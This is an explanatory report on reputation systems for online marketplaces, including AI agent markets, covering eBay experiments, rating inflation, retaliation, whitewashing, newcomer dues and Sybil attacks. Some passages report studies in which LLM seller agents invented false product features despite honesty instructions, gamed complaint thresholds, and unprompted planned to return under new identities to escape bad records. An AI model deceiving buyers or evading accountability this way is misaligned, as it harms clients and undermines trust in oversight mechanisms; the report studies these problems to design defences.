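| Helps a party in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a party in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

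A marketplace should excuse a translator for declining jobs from clients known for not paying. Marking it down for every refusal would repeat the mistake of image scoring. Under stern judging, the marketplace would also penalise translators that worked for those clients. This puts more pressure on cheats, but a client with an undeserved bad reputation might find nobody willing to work for it.

Both of the better rules need shared information. If an observer doesn't know that a client is a cheat, a translator's justified refusal looks like bad conduct, and others may then refuse the translator. A marketplace can reduce such errors by keeping one common record and storing the client's standing at the time of each refusal.

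Agents must also learn how their conduct affects their standing. Lin and colleagues placed a learning agent in simulated populations that used rules of this kind. With each of four standard learning methods, the agent ended up treating every recipient alike. It earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have produced when it used a new method that traces how each action changes its standing and later rewards.

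### How much a good reputation pays

A good reputation deters cheating only if it is worth more than the money a seller could gain by cheating. Comparing prices on eBay gives a poor estimate of that value, because highly rated sellers may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) therefore ran an experiment with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000. The dealer sold matched pairs of lots, randomly assigning one of each pair to the established name and the other to one of seven new names. The descriptions contained the same information, and the dealer gave every buyer the same service.

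Across 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to nearly 19% more. Some of the premium may also have come from repeat customers rather than the score. Counting each bidder once per lot, the dealer's past customers made up 24% of bidders on the established seller's lots and 11% on the new sellers' lots.

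If the premium is $1.20 a sale, losing it on about 12 later sales would cancel out a $15 gain from cheating one buyer. That should deter a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, as long as cheating damages the score. It would not deter someone who planned to make one large fraudulent sale and leave.

Resnick and colleagues also tested whether negative ratings hurt sellers. They bought from three of the new sellers and gave each of them one or two negative ratings, then compared them with similar sellers who had none. The sellers with negative ratings sold 14 of 35 lots and the others sold 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no sign that buyers paid the sellers with negative ratings less. Yet buyers had reason to worry about a negative rating. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no bad ones got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7%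 of sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers who already had exactly one neutral or negative rating.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the negative comments were vague and came from accounts with no history. Resnick and colleagues think the comments did no detectable harm mainly because buyers didn't see them. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the overall score, so a seller with 12 positive ratings and one negative looked almost the same as one with 11 positive. eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings in 2003, and another study that Resnick and colleagues cite found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change. The experiment's result may therefore not apply to sites that display negative ratings clearly.

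In a review of 15 earlier eBay studies, most found that better ratings raised prices or sales, but the size of the effect varied and a few found none. Since then, the scores have become less useful for telling sellers apart. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels report in *Engineering cooperation*, a recent encyclopedia entry, that the average eBay trader has 99.3% positive ratings and the median trader has 100%.

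### Why ratings drift upward

In the freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, the share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces for which they could get data. The increase could mean that the work improved or that clients lowered their standards.

To separate the two explanations, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from clients' written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become somewhat more favourable, but the star ratings had risen much more. The researchers attributed over half the rise to lower standards. If clients had also become more generous in their comments, the true share would be higher.

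The marketplace had also begun asking clients for a private rating that neither the worker nor future clients would see. Over ten months, private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave four or more stars in public.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the drift to the harm a bad rating does to a worker. When few workers have five stars, a worker with four can still find jobs. Once nearly everyone has five, four stars drives clients away. So a client with a mild complaint gives five to avoid harming the worker or receiving an angry message. This raises the average and makes four stars even more damaging.

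The marketplace then started showing future clients the average of each worker's recent private ratings. Workers still usually couldn't tell who had given which rating, but the private ratings immediately began to rise, at a pace that would bring the average to the maximum in about seven years. The written comments changed little. Anonymity therefore doesn't solve the problem, because clients also hold back criticism out of concern for the worker.

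A marketplace may get more accurate reports by asking narrower questions. A client can generously give a translation five stars instead of four, but has less room to be generous when asked whether 30 of 200 files were unreadable. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels mention recent research in which questions and scales tailored to a marketplace's trust problems produced more informative ratings.

### Retaliation, and how eBay changed its system

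On eBay, buyers had a more direct reason to rate kindly, because a seller could retaliate against a bad rating by leaving one too. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton and colleagues found strong signs of such retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. When both sides left a rating and the seller went second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer went second. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

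Retaliation mattered to buyers because many of them also sold goods, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles. Sellers had another reason to retaliate because the two sides could agree to withdraw their ratings, and a buyer who had just received a negative rating was more likely to agree. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* that commonly used withdrawal rules can backfire by encouraging such strategic behaviour.

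But reciprocity also helped the system by putting more good transactions on record, since a seller could leave a positive rating and ask for one back. A redesign that prevented retaliation might therefore reduce the number of ratings.

Bolton and colleagues compared two proposals. The first was a blind system, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the deadline has passed. The freelance site RentACoder switched to such a system in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The second proposal kept eBay's two-way ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating that sellers couldn't answer or trace to a particular buyer.

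They tested both with 192 students in a 60-round laboratory market. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller received the winner's payment before choosing what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Participants took turns as buyers and sellers, and paid a small fee to leave a rating. Buyers couldn't cheat, so a negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation.

| | Original rules | Blind ratings | Added detailed ratings |
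|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left an ordinary rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Gain in efficiency over the original rules | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% |

Efficiency here means the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved, which was 47% under the original rules. Both redesigns led buyers to rate mediocre quality more harshly, but blind ratings also led fewer people to leave a rating. The difference between the two redesigns could be partly due to chance, since each had only eight independent groups. Quality collapsed in the last few rounds under all three systems, as expected when sellers have no future business to protect.

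eBay added the detailed ratings in 2007. In 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers who had been getting poorer ratings than others got better ones after the 2008 change, though still not as good as everyone else's. Buyers who no longer feared retaliation should have become stricter, so the improvement suggests that these sellers had started to behave better. A general drift toward generous ratings could explain some of it, however.

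### Paying for honest reports

A marketplace can also give raters a financial reason to be honest, even if it can't check whether their reports are true. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's.

In the earlier example, a translator that failed its first job had a 63% chance of succeeding at the next one, and a translator that succeeded had a 90% chance. The marketplace turns each report into the matching forecast and pays the rater $1 minus the square of the forecast's error.

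Suppose a client's job failed. If the client reports this honestly, the marketplace forecasts a 63% chance of success for the next client, and the payment averages 77 cents. If the client falsely reports success, the forecast is 90% and the payment averages 69 cents. Lying about a successful job would also reduce the average payment, by about 7 cents.

The scheme works only if a rater expects the others to be honest. If all raters agreed to report success every time, each would earn more than by telling the truth. Bolton and colleagues also point out that the proposal doesn't deal with ratings biased by reciprocity. If an honest rating earns a client 7 cents but could provoke a retaliatory rating that loses it $50 of business, the client won't rate honestly.

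### Penalising AI sellers without knowing the truth

A marketplace often receives only complaints and can't check whether they are justified. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this problem with AI agents that wrote product descriptions and competed for sales. The agents saw some of each product's true features and could invent others, such as "fully waterproof". They often did so even when told to be honest. Across six wordings of the instruction, with the pressure to win sales held fixed, between 43% and 93% of the features they added were false, depending on the model.

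Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so a penalty for every complaint hurts honest sellers. Yang and colleagues' rule ignores complaints up to a threshold and then subtracts from the seller's reputation

*c*(1 + *kr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *τ* is the threshold, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *k* set the strength of the penalty. Their threshold was 7.5%, and *k* was 3.6. If 10% of buyers complain and *c* is 1, a seller with no reputation to speak of would be penalised 0.025, while one with a perfect reputation would lose 0.115. The rule treats trusted sellers more harshly because buyers examine their claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

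In simulated markets, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a version of the Beta system and 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the threshold. The rule also did best overall at protecting buyers without hurting honest sellers. It reduced the harm from dishonest sellers partly by sending them fewer customers.

The penalty by itself barely changed how much the agents lied. They became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a short note, after their score had fallen, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop, without mentioning honesty. With a lasting reminder of that lesson, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note given at the same times had almost no effect, and leaving out the note made no difference to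 agents who weren't penalized for lying. Explaining the penalty in advance was much less effective.

A marketplace controls its penalties but usually not the instructions that a seller's owner writes. An owner who wants to stop losing sales has a reason to add such a note, but one who plans to cheat and leave does not. The four models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also much less capable than current ones, which may respond better to penalties even without such a note.

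Newer models may also be better at exploiting the threshold. A seller that knew exactly where it was could lie as much as possible while staying below it. When told to try this, the models in the study lied so much that their reputations collapsed. A marketplace could make the threshold harder to exploit by keeping it secret or varying it.

### Keeping separate records for separate tasks

A high overall score can mislead a client when the job differs from the agent's past work. Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two AI agents competing to check the security of financial software that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The second has done 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, confirmed by human experts.

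Under the Beta formula, the first agent scores 0.92 on its debugging record, and the second scores 0.86 on all its jobs together. A marketplace with one score per agent would recommend the first, although finding an ordinary bug is different from finding a weakness an attacker could exploit. Chishti and colleagues instead propose a separate reputation card for each kind of task, and the second agent would score about 0.83 on its security card.

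How the work was checked matters too. In the example, the first agent has also done ten security jobs, which only an automated scanner checked. If it passed all ten and they counted in full, its security score would be 0.92, ahead of the second agent's. If a scanner's approval counted for a tenth as much as an expert's, the first agent's score would be 0.67. The marketplace could then reject the first agent for this job or require a larger deposit. It could also give the agent smaller audits under expert review to build up its record.

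Nobody has yet tested the AgentReputation proposal in a working market, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how strong a check is. The figure of a tenth is therefore a guess, and in this example which agent gets the job depends on it. There is better evidence for separating tasks. Filippas and colleagues cite a 2015 study of online work in which reputation scores predicted performance better when they took the job category into account.

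The narrower the categories, the less evidence each contains. A translator with 100 jobs spread over 20 categories averages only five in each, so it would look like a newcomer almost everywhere. A marketplace can give partial credit for related experience, for example by counting four successful sales contracts as one successful lease. It can set that rate by checking how well success at one task has predicted success at the other. For the importer, the useful division might be between typed and scanned contracts.

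## Admitting newcomers

A bad record harms an agent only while the agent keeps its name. In the earlier example, a translator's score fell to 0.37 after its owner switched to a cheaper model. A newcomer scores 0.50 under the same formula, so the owner would gain by dropping the account and opening another. Researchers call this whitewashing. The marketplace could prevent it by starting newcomers at 0.30, but many clients who would have tried an honest newcomer at 0.50 would then turn it away.

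Language models can produce plans for whitewashing without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which agents using GPT-4o, an older model, bought and sold goods of hidden quality. The researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted. Nobody had told the sellers to exploit the system, but about 63% of the answers showed an intention to return under a new identity.

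Distrust can also do harm. Friedman and Resnick (2001) recount in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* how a girl who said she was 15 deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards many members stopped posting. The group began checking that members really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation is possible when names are free. In their model, the members of a large population meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, new players replace a share *α* of the population. Everyone can look up what a player has done under its current name, but the player can take a new name for free and then look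 like any other newcomer.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken the rule in the previous period. If players could change names freely, a player could defect, collect 2 points, and come back under a new name that others would welcome.

The players could instead threaten to defect forever after anyone's first defection. That would deter deliberate cheating, but a single mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, would also end cooperation. If 10,000 players each make a mistake once in 1,000 moves, only about one period in 22,000 passes without a mistake, so cooperation would collapse almost immediately.

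Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay dues: a newcomer always cooperates, but a veteran with a clean record may defect against it. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans with clean records. Everyone defects against a veteran that breaks these rules, so its best option is to take a new name and pay dues again.

Suppose 10% of players leave each period. A veteran who cheats gains 1 point. It has a 90% chance of staying for the next period, when it will be a newcomer. It then loses 2 points if it meets a veteran who exploits it, which happens nine times in ten, and 1 point if it meets another newcomer, whom it could have exploited as a veteran. The average loss is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 points. This exceeds the 1-point gain, so veterans can deter cheating by exploiting newcomers in only 58% of periods, which a public random signal can select.

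When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average payoff is

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. With *α* at 0.1, the loss is 5.3%. At any time, 9% of players are veterans facing a newcomer, 58% of them defect, and each defection costs the pair 1 point in total. The loss would be 11% if a fifth of the players left each period, and 0.5% if one in a hundred did. Dues are therefore most costly in a market with many new arrivals.

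Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to make cheating and starting again unprofitable, and the most efficient way to create that gap is for veterans to take from newcomers. Punishing newcomers only after a period with an unusual number of defections wouldn't deter anyone in a large population, because one player's defection hardly changes the total. It might seem fairer, though, since more newcomers are likely to be returning cheats after such a period.

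The proof also implies that starting small, as in the models of gradual trust, wastes more than dues do. If a veteran refuses to deal with a newcomer, each loses the point it would have earned from cooperation, so a penalty of 1 point on the newcomer wastes 2. If the veteran exploits the newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains 1, so each point of penalty wastes only half a point. A deal at a low stake is a partial refusal and wastes as much per point of penalty as a full refusal. However, all newcomers in this model have the same motives, apart from a few malicious players in one version. A client that doesn't know whether a seller is honest or able also learns something from a small first deal, which may justify the waste.

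Newcomers to real markets face dues in several forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped to established buyers immediately but waited for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods. People who traded cards online for the game *Magic* expected a trader without a reputation to send their cards first. New sellers may also have to accept lower prices, as the postcard dealer probably did when selling from new eBay accounts.

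A lower price is a better form of dues than permission to cheat, because the client still gets the work. If a new translator charges $50 instead of $60 for its first three jobs, it pays $30 in dues. This would deter an owner who could gain $20 by cheating and starting again, but not one who could steal $5,000. Gatta and colleagues point out that starting again also costs an owner the business lost while rebuilding a record, so whitewashing can be expensive even where a new account is free.

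### Entry fees

A marketplace can collect the dues itself by charging a fee for each new name. With a fee, unlike a deposit, nobody has to judge who has cheated. A slow registration process would also discourage whitewashing, but it wastes everyone's time, whereas a fee only moves money from one party to another.

The marketplace could share the fees among existing members, so that people who stayed for an average time would get their money back. But those who expected to leave early would lose out, and others might stay only to collect payments. If the marketplace keeps the fees or gives them to charity, differences in members' wealth are a problem.

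Friedman and Resnick give an example in which no single entry fee both admits poor members and deters rich ones from cheating. In it, 10% of members leave each period, and a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor member but only 0.01 points to a rich one. Under full cooperation, a member can expect 10 points over its lifetime, so a poor member would pay at most $10 to join. A rich member gains 1 point by cheating and has a 90% chance of staying and needing a new name, so the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about $111, to deter it.

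A marketplace for AI agents would face the same problem, since a well-funded fraudster can pay a fee that keeps out a student with a good translation program. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment network in which new agents can get some initial trust from a designated root. That trust isn't free, so owners face an entry cost each time they register another agent.

### One anonymous identifier per person

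Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to let each person have one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier per marketplace. People could still open ordinary accounts, but others would distrust those accounts. Someone who chooses the once-in-a-lifetime identifier commits to keeping their record, so others can trust them from the first day. Full cooperation is then possible, apart from mistakes, and newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment before they are trusted.

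The issuer must know who has already received an identifier, but it need not know which one they received. A method called a blind signature makes this possible. For a translator's owner, it would work like this:

1. The owner creates a new pair of keys. The public key will be the translator's identifier.
2. The owner disguises the public key by combining it with a random number, then signs the request with another key that is tied to the owner's legal identity.
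3. The issuer checks who is asking and that this person has no identifier for this marketplace yet. It then signs the disguised key.
4. The owner removes the random number, which leaves the issuer's valid signature on the original public key.
5. The owner shows this certificate to clients and signs messages with the matching private key. Clients can check both signatures without learning who the owner is.

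Friedman and Resnick compare the process to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer can't read.

Small numbers show why the disguise comes off cleanly. Suppose the issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Only the issuer knows to use the seventh power, but anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder, which should give back the original number. The owner wants a signature on 5 and picks 2 as the random number. The owner cubes 2 to get 8, multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28. The owner divides by 2 and gets 14, which is the correct signature for 5, since 14³ is 2,744 and leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody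 can work out the secret power.)

The issuer might still guess who owns an identifier if it appears in the marketplace just after someone asked for one. The owner can avoid this by waiting a random time before using it.

The designer must also decide how much of a person's activity one identifier should cover. If it covers every auction site, a cheat can't escape by moving to another site, but anyone can connect all of a member's sales. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys and would rather keep the two apart.

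A permanent identifier also makes an undeserved bad record harder to escape. In the model, the punishment for a mistake lasts one period. A marketplace that issues only one identifier per person should likewise give old failures less weight and allow appeals.

### How present schemes compare

The method needs a way to tell whether two requests come from different people. According to *Clear Human Web* (2026), an authority that issues credentials against government ID numbers can do this easily, but establishing one that users worldwide trust is hard, and asking for sensitive information scares people away. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes a proposed voting system that would rely on the European Union's digital identity wallet, which can give strong guarantees that each voter is a real person.

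Other schemes check that each user is a unique human without asking for a legal name. At a "pseudonym party", people collect credentials in person. World ID uses biometrics to issue one credential per human. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October 2026 that users still had to visit one of the company's scanners, called Orbs, to get its proof of being human. The same month, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported new tools for banks and for verifying agents. *TwoStepDemocracy* notes that nobody has yet adopted proof of personhood on a large scale and that strong identity checks make joining harder.

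Proof of personhood prevents whitewashing only if a marketplace can also recognise someone who returns. SyRA, a system *Clear Human Web* describes, comes closest to Friedman and Resnick's idea. It turns an existing identity into one pseudonym for each setting, and nobody can link a person's pseudonyms across settings. In the paper's own design, a website receives a limited number of anonymous tokens per person but no pseudonym, so it can limit how often somebody enters but can't refuse a particular cheat. *Clear Human Web* notes that adding a pseudonym for each site and period would fix this.

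People can also give their credentials to others. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that guarantees of this kind hold only if nobody can resell or share a credential and no automated agent can generate one. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their true identities. But someone who never plans to sell translations loses little by renting out an identifier for a translation market, and may need the money.

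AI agents raise a further problem, because an owner can copy them at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that one-per-person schemes don't carry over to agents, and suggests that a definition of a unique agent might instead use model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits. A marketplace that mainly needs to prevent whitewashing could issue one anonymous identifier to each owner instead of counting agents. An owner could then run 50 agents, but all of them would share the consequences if one cheated.

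### What a first job is worth

Even if a marketplace keeps out returning cheats, its clients won't know which honest newcomers are any good. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) measured how much newcomers gain from a chance to show their ability.

In 2010 she invited data-entry workers on oDesk, a freelance site that later became part of Upwork, to apply for ten-hour jobs copying census records into spreadsheets. Of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random. She rated them from one to five based on their performance, and matched the distribution of her ratings to the one such workers usually received on the site.

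Half of the workers she hired could receive only a short, friendly comment with no useful information. The other half could receive a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and care in following instructions. The ethics committee allowed detailed comments only for workers rated four or higher, so some in the second group didn't get one.

The table shows the share of workers who found other work on oDesk in the next two months, and average earnings from it, including workers who earned nothing:

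| | Not hired | Hired, short comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No previous oDesk job | 12%, $10 | 30%, $27 | Not significantly different from short comment |
| Previous oDesk jobs | 55%, $121 | 53%, $101 | 69%, $187 |

One short job with an ordinary rating nearly tripled the newcomers' later earnings. It made no significant difference to experienced workers, who already had ratings, but detailed comments helped them. The average gain in earnings for all the hired workers was about $20 after two months and $66 after six. Pallais had spent an average of $16.64 to hire each worker.

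Pallais found little evidence that the workers did better afterward because they had gained skills from the job, or because employers were impressed that somebody had hired them. The job lasted at most ten hours and included no training. While it was under way, other employers could see that she had hired these workers but couldn't see their ratings, and the workers were no more likely than the rest to find other jobs. They began to do better in the week after their ratings appeared.

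Detailed information also hurt some workers. Among those rated four or five, revealing that they had missed the deadline lowered their later earnings by about $35, while revealing that they had met it raised earnings by $24.

To check whether the newcomers had only taken work from others, Pallais compared job categories and found that employment grew more in those that had received many of her workers than in those that had received few. By her most cautious estimate, the market gained over $2,700 in six months after all costs, even though nobody used the spreadsheets. This comparison wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the effects on the workers themselves.

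### Why employers offer too few first chances

An employer that tries a newcomer bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a trial costs an employer $20, and one newcomer in four is excellent and produces an extra $200 of value in later jobs. The average trial is worth $50. But once the excellent worker has a public rating, other employers bid up that worker's pay. If the first employer keeps only $20 of the extra $200, a trial earns it $5 on average and costs it $20, so it hires somebody with experience instead.

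A public record weakens the earlier argument for trusting a stranger in the hope of a long relationship. That argument assumed that a good partner would continue on the same terms, but a good partner with a public record can ask for more or leave.

Newcomers would often pay for a first chance, but on oDesk they couldn't accept a negative wage, and workers generally can't promise to keep their rates low after they have proved themselves. By contrast, the owner of an AI translator can offer the first job for free or pay a second translator to check the result. But clients have less need to try an unknown agent when they can hire another copy of a proven one.

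### Other ways in

Tests can show a newcomer's ability before they have any clients. oDesk offered about 300 tests, and the workers in Pallais's study with no previous jobs there had passed nearly three each on average, but few of them found work. Pallais notes that a test may not show whether somebody is dedicated or reliable.

An established party can also vouch for a newcomer. On oDesk, experienced workers ran agencies that took a share of members' earnings and displayed the agency's average rating on each member's profile. Pallais cites research by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. The advantage disappeared once members had their own ratings. Agencies have a reason to choose members carefully, because a bad member lowers the rating that helps all the others. The arrangement is less useful if an agency's owner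 can also escape a bad reputation by starting over under a new identity.

A newcomer to one market may have a good record in another. *TwoStepDemocracy* describes Human Passport, which links an account to outside evidence such as activity on other websites. But people choose which evidence to link, so a seller with one good record and one bad one will show only the good one. A marketplace can trust such evidence more if an identifier that each person can get only once covers both markets.

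A market's own records are no help with newcomers until someone takes the first risk. *Anduin* (2026) describes a reputation system for agent marketplaces that uses payment histories. In this system, a new provider has no rating for a buyer until at least one similar buyer has used that provider. New buyers have no history either, and may have to start from lists of approved providers.

A marketplace has a better reason than any single client to pay for newcomers' first jobs, since it can earn commission on all the work that follows. It could subsidise clients who hire newcomers or, like Pallais, buy a small job from each newcomer and publish an honest evaluation. Pallais recommends that governments running such schemes also hire some workers whom employers already rate highly, so that taking part doesn't suggest weakness. But if owners can open new accounts freely, a cheat could collect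 the subsidy repeatedly, so subsidised trials work best with some limit on new identities.

Sellers can also pay for early feedback themselves. In 2012 the Chinese marketplace Taobao began letting sellers offer a small rebate to buyers who left an informative review. The seller deposited the money in advance, and an algorithm judged whether the review was detailed enough, regardless of whether it was favourable. Good sellers have more reason to offer the rebate because they gain from honest reviews, which would expose a bad seller's faults.

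*Buying reputation as a signal of quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2020) found that sellers mostly offered rebates for written feedback on high-quality products, especially ones without established feedback, and that the rebates increased sales by 36%. The 2016 version of the study used data on nearly seven million transactions and compared the same seller's sales of the same product with and without a rebate. Ratings without any words rose by 14%, although buyers who left them couldn't claim the rebate. This suggests that the offer attracted buyers not only by lowering the price but also by making the seller look confident.

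The rebates didn't make reviews more favourable. But in an eBay experiment by Cabral and Li, cited by Li and colleagues, sellers who paid for any feedback at all received more favourable ratings. A marketplace that allows such payments should therefore control them itself and pay for detailed feedback.

Sellers chose when to offer rebates, so some of the increase in sales could have come from other changes they made at the same time, such as better pictures. The signal is also cheap to imitate, because the average cash rebate was only 1.4 yuan (about 20 US cents) and bad reviews arrive too late to affect a seller who plans to take the money and disappear.

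## Forged records and abandoned reputations

An agent's owner can abuse a reputation system by forging a good record, or by earning a real one and then using it to cheat clients. Catching every fake review would not prevent the second kind of abuse, because an agent could serve 500 clients well and then disappear with the next 50 clients' money. Forgery also makes this more attractive, since an owner who can quickly forge a new record loses little by abandoning the old one.

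### Fake accounts that vouch for each other

The usual way to forge a record is to open many accounts that pose as independent clients. Computer scientists call these Sybil identities. The translator's owner might open 50 client accounts, hire the translator from each and give it five stars. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all parties having similar resources. A marketplace could require anyone opening an account to solve a computing puzzle, but an owner with 50 times as many computers as anyone else could still open 50 accounts.

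If a marketplace can't keep fake accounts out, it can try to score agents in a way that makes fake accounts useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that the only symmetric rule that does this is one that gives everybody the same score. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the accounts doesn't change the scores, so only the pattern of reports matters.

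The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose a translator ranks near the bottom and a firm called A ranks first. The translator's owner creates a fake twin of every other agent and copies every report, so if B praised A, fake B praises fake A. The fakes also report on the translator as the real agents did, and the translator reports on each fake as it did on the original. The market now has two mirrored halves with the translator in the middle. A symmetric rule gives matching agents the same score, so fake A scores the same as A. The owner now controls one of the two top-ranked agents without having deceived any real reviewer.

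A rule can do better if it calculates scores from the standpoint of one client, whom the forger can't copy. One such rule, called maximum flow, treats good reports as pipes that carry trust. Suppose A has done ten good jobs for the importer, and the translator has done three for A. At most three units of trust can then flow from the importer to the translator. The translator can add a hundred fake accounts that praise each other thousands of times, but any trust that reaches them must pass through the three-unit pipe, so none can score more than three.

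Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, agree that maximum flow resists fake accounts in Cheng and Friedman's sense, but point out that the fakes can still profit together. Maximum flow scores each account separately, so all hundred fakes can score three. If a score of three is enough to win a $60 order paid in advance, the owner can collect $6,000. A marketplace could prevent this by making all the accounts share the three units.

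They also note a weakness in a personalised version of PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that works much like EigenTrust. Two accounts that praise only each other can also build up standing here by passing it back and forth, and returning a fixed share to trusted parties limits the gain but doesn't eliminate it. If that share is 15%, an attacker's main account ends up with 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6 units, for every unit it receives from honest agents.

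Scoring from one client's standpoint also disadvantages newcomers. Maximum flow gives an honest translator a score of zero if nobody with a link to the importer has ever hired that translator.

### A public registry of AI agents

The ERC-8004 standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It set up a public registry of agent identities, where anyone can register an agent and receive a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can sell or give away the token. In a second registry, clients leave reviews made up of a number and labels for what it measures. A third registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as hardware attestations, but it was not yet running on the main networks in May.

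Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
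| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were therefore not agents that anyone could hire. On Ethereum, 53% didn't point to any file, and about 49,000 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same description of a trading agent. Even the 3% to 15% in the table may include services that didn't work, because the researchers counted what the files declared. The owner of an empty registration may be reserving a name for later rather than committing fraud. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them to separate addresses, as a platform registering its users would.

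The registry's only rule against self-praise is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't review it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they hired the agent, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers hadn't made any payments of the type that agents there normally accept.

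The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and a review can be almost any number, so one review can ruin any score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting reviews to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few reviews that a forger could still raise their scores easily. If an agent has two reviews averaging 85, one more of 100 raises the average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra top rating to reach 90. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of a fake review.

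The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 5, some score them from 0 to 100, and others record an agent's revenue in dollars. The standard is designed to allow this, and includes a warning to clients not to average reviews from everybody. Clients or specialised rating services decide which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues report that the expected systems for rating the reviewers don't yet exist.

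### How reliable the flags are

Traupman argues that if a marketplace can't stop people creating fake accounts, its best defence is to detect them and discount their reports. Xiong and colleagues did this by tracing the funding of reviewers' blockchain accounts. A new account needs a little currency to pay fees, so they looked up who had first sent it to each reviewer, then traced that sender's first funds in the same way. They flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source, unless that source was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that many unrelated people may use.

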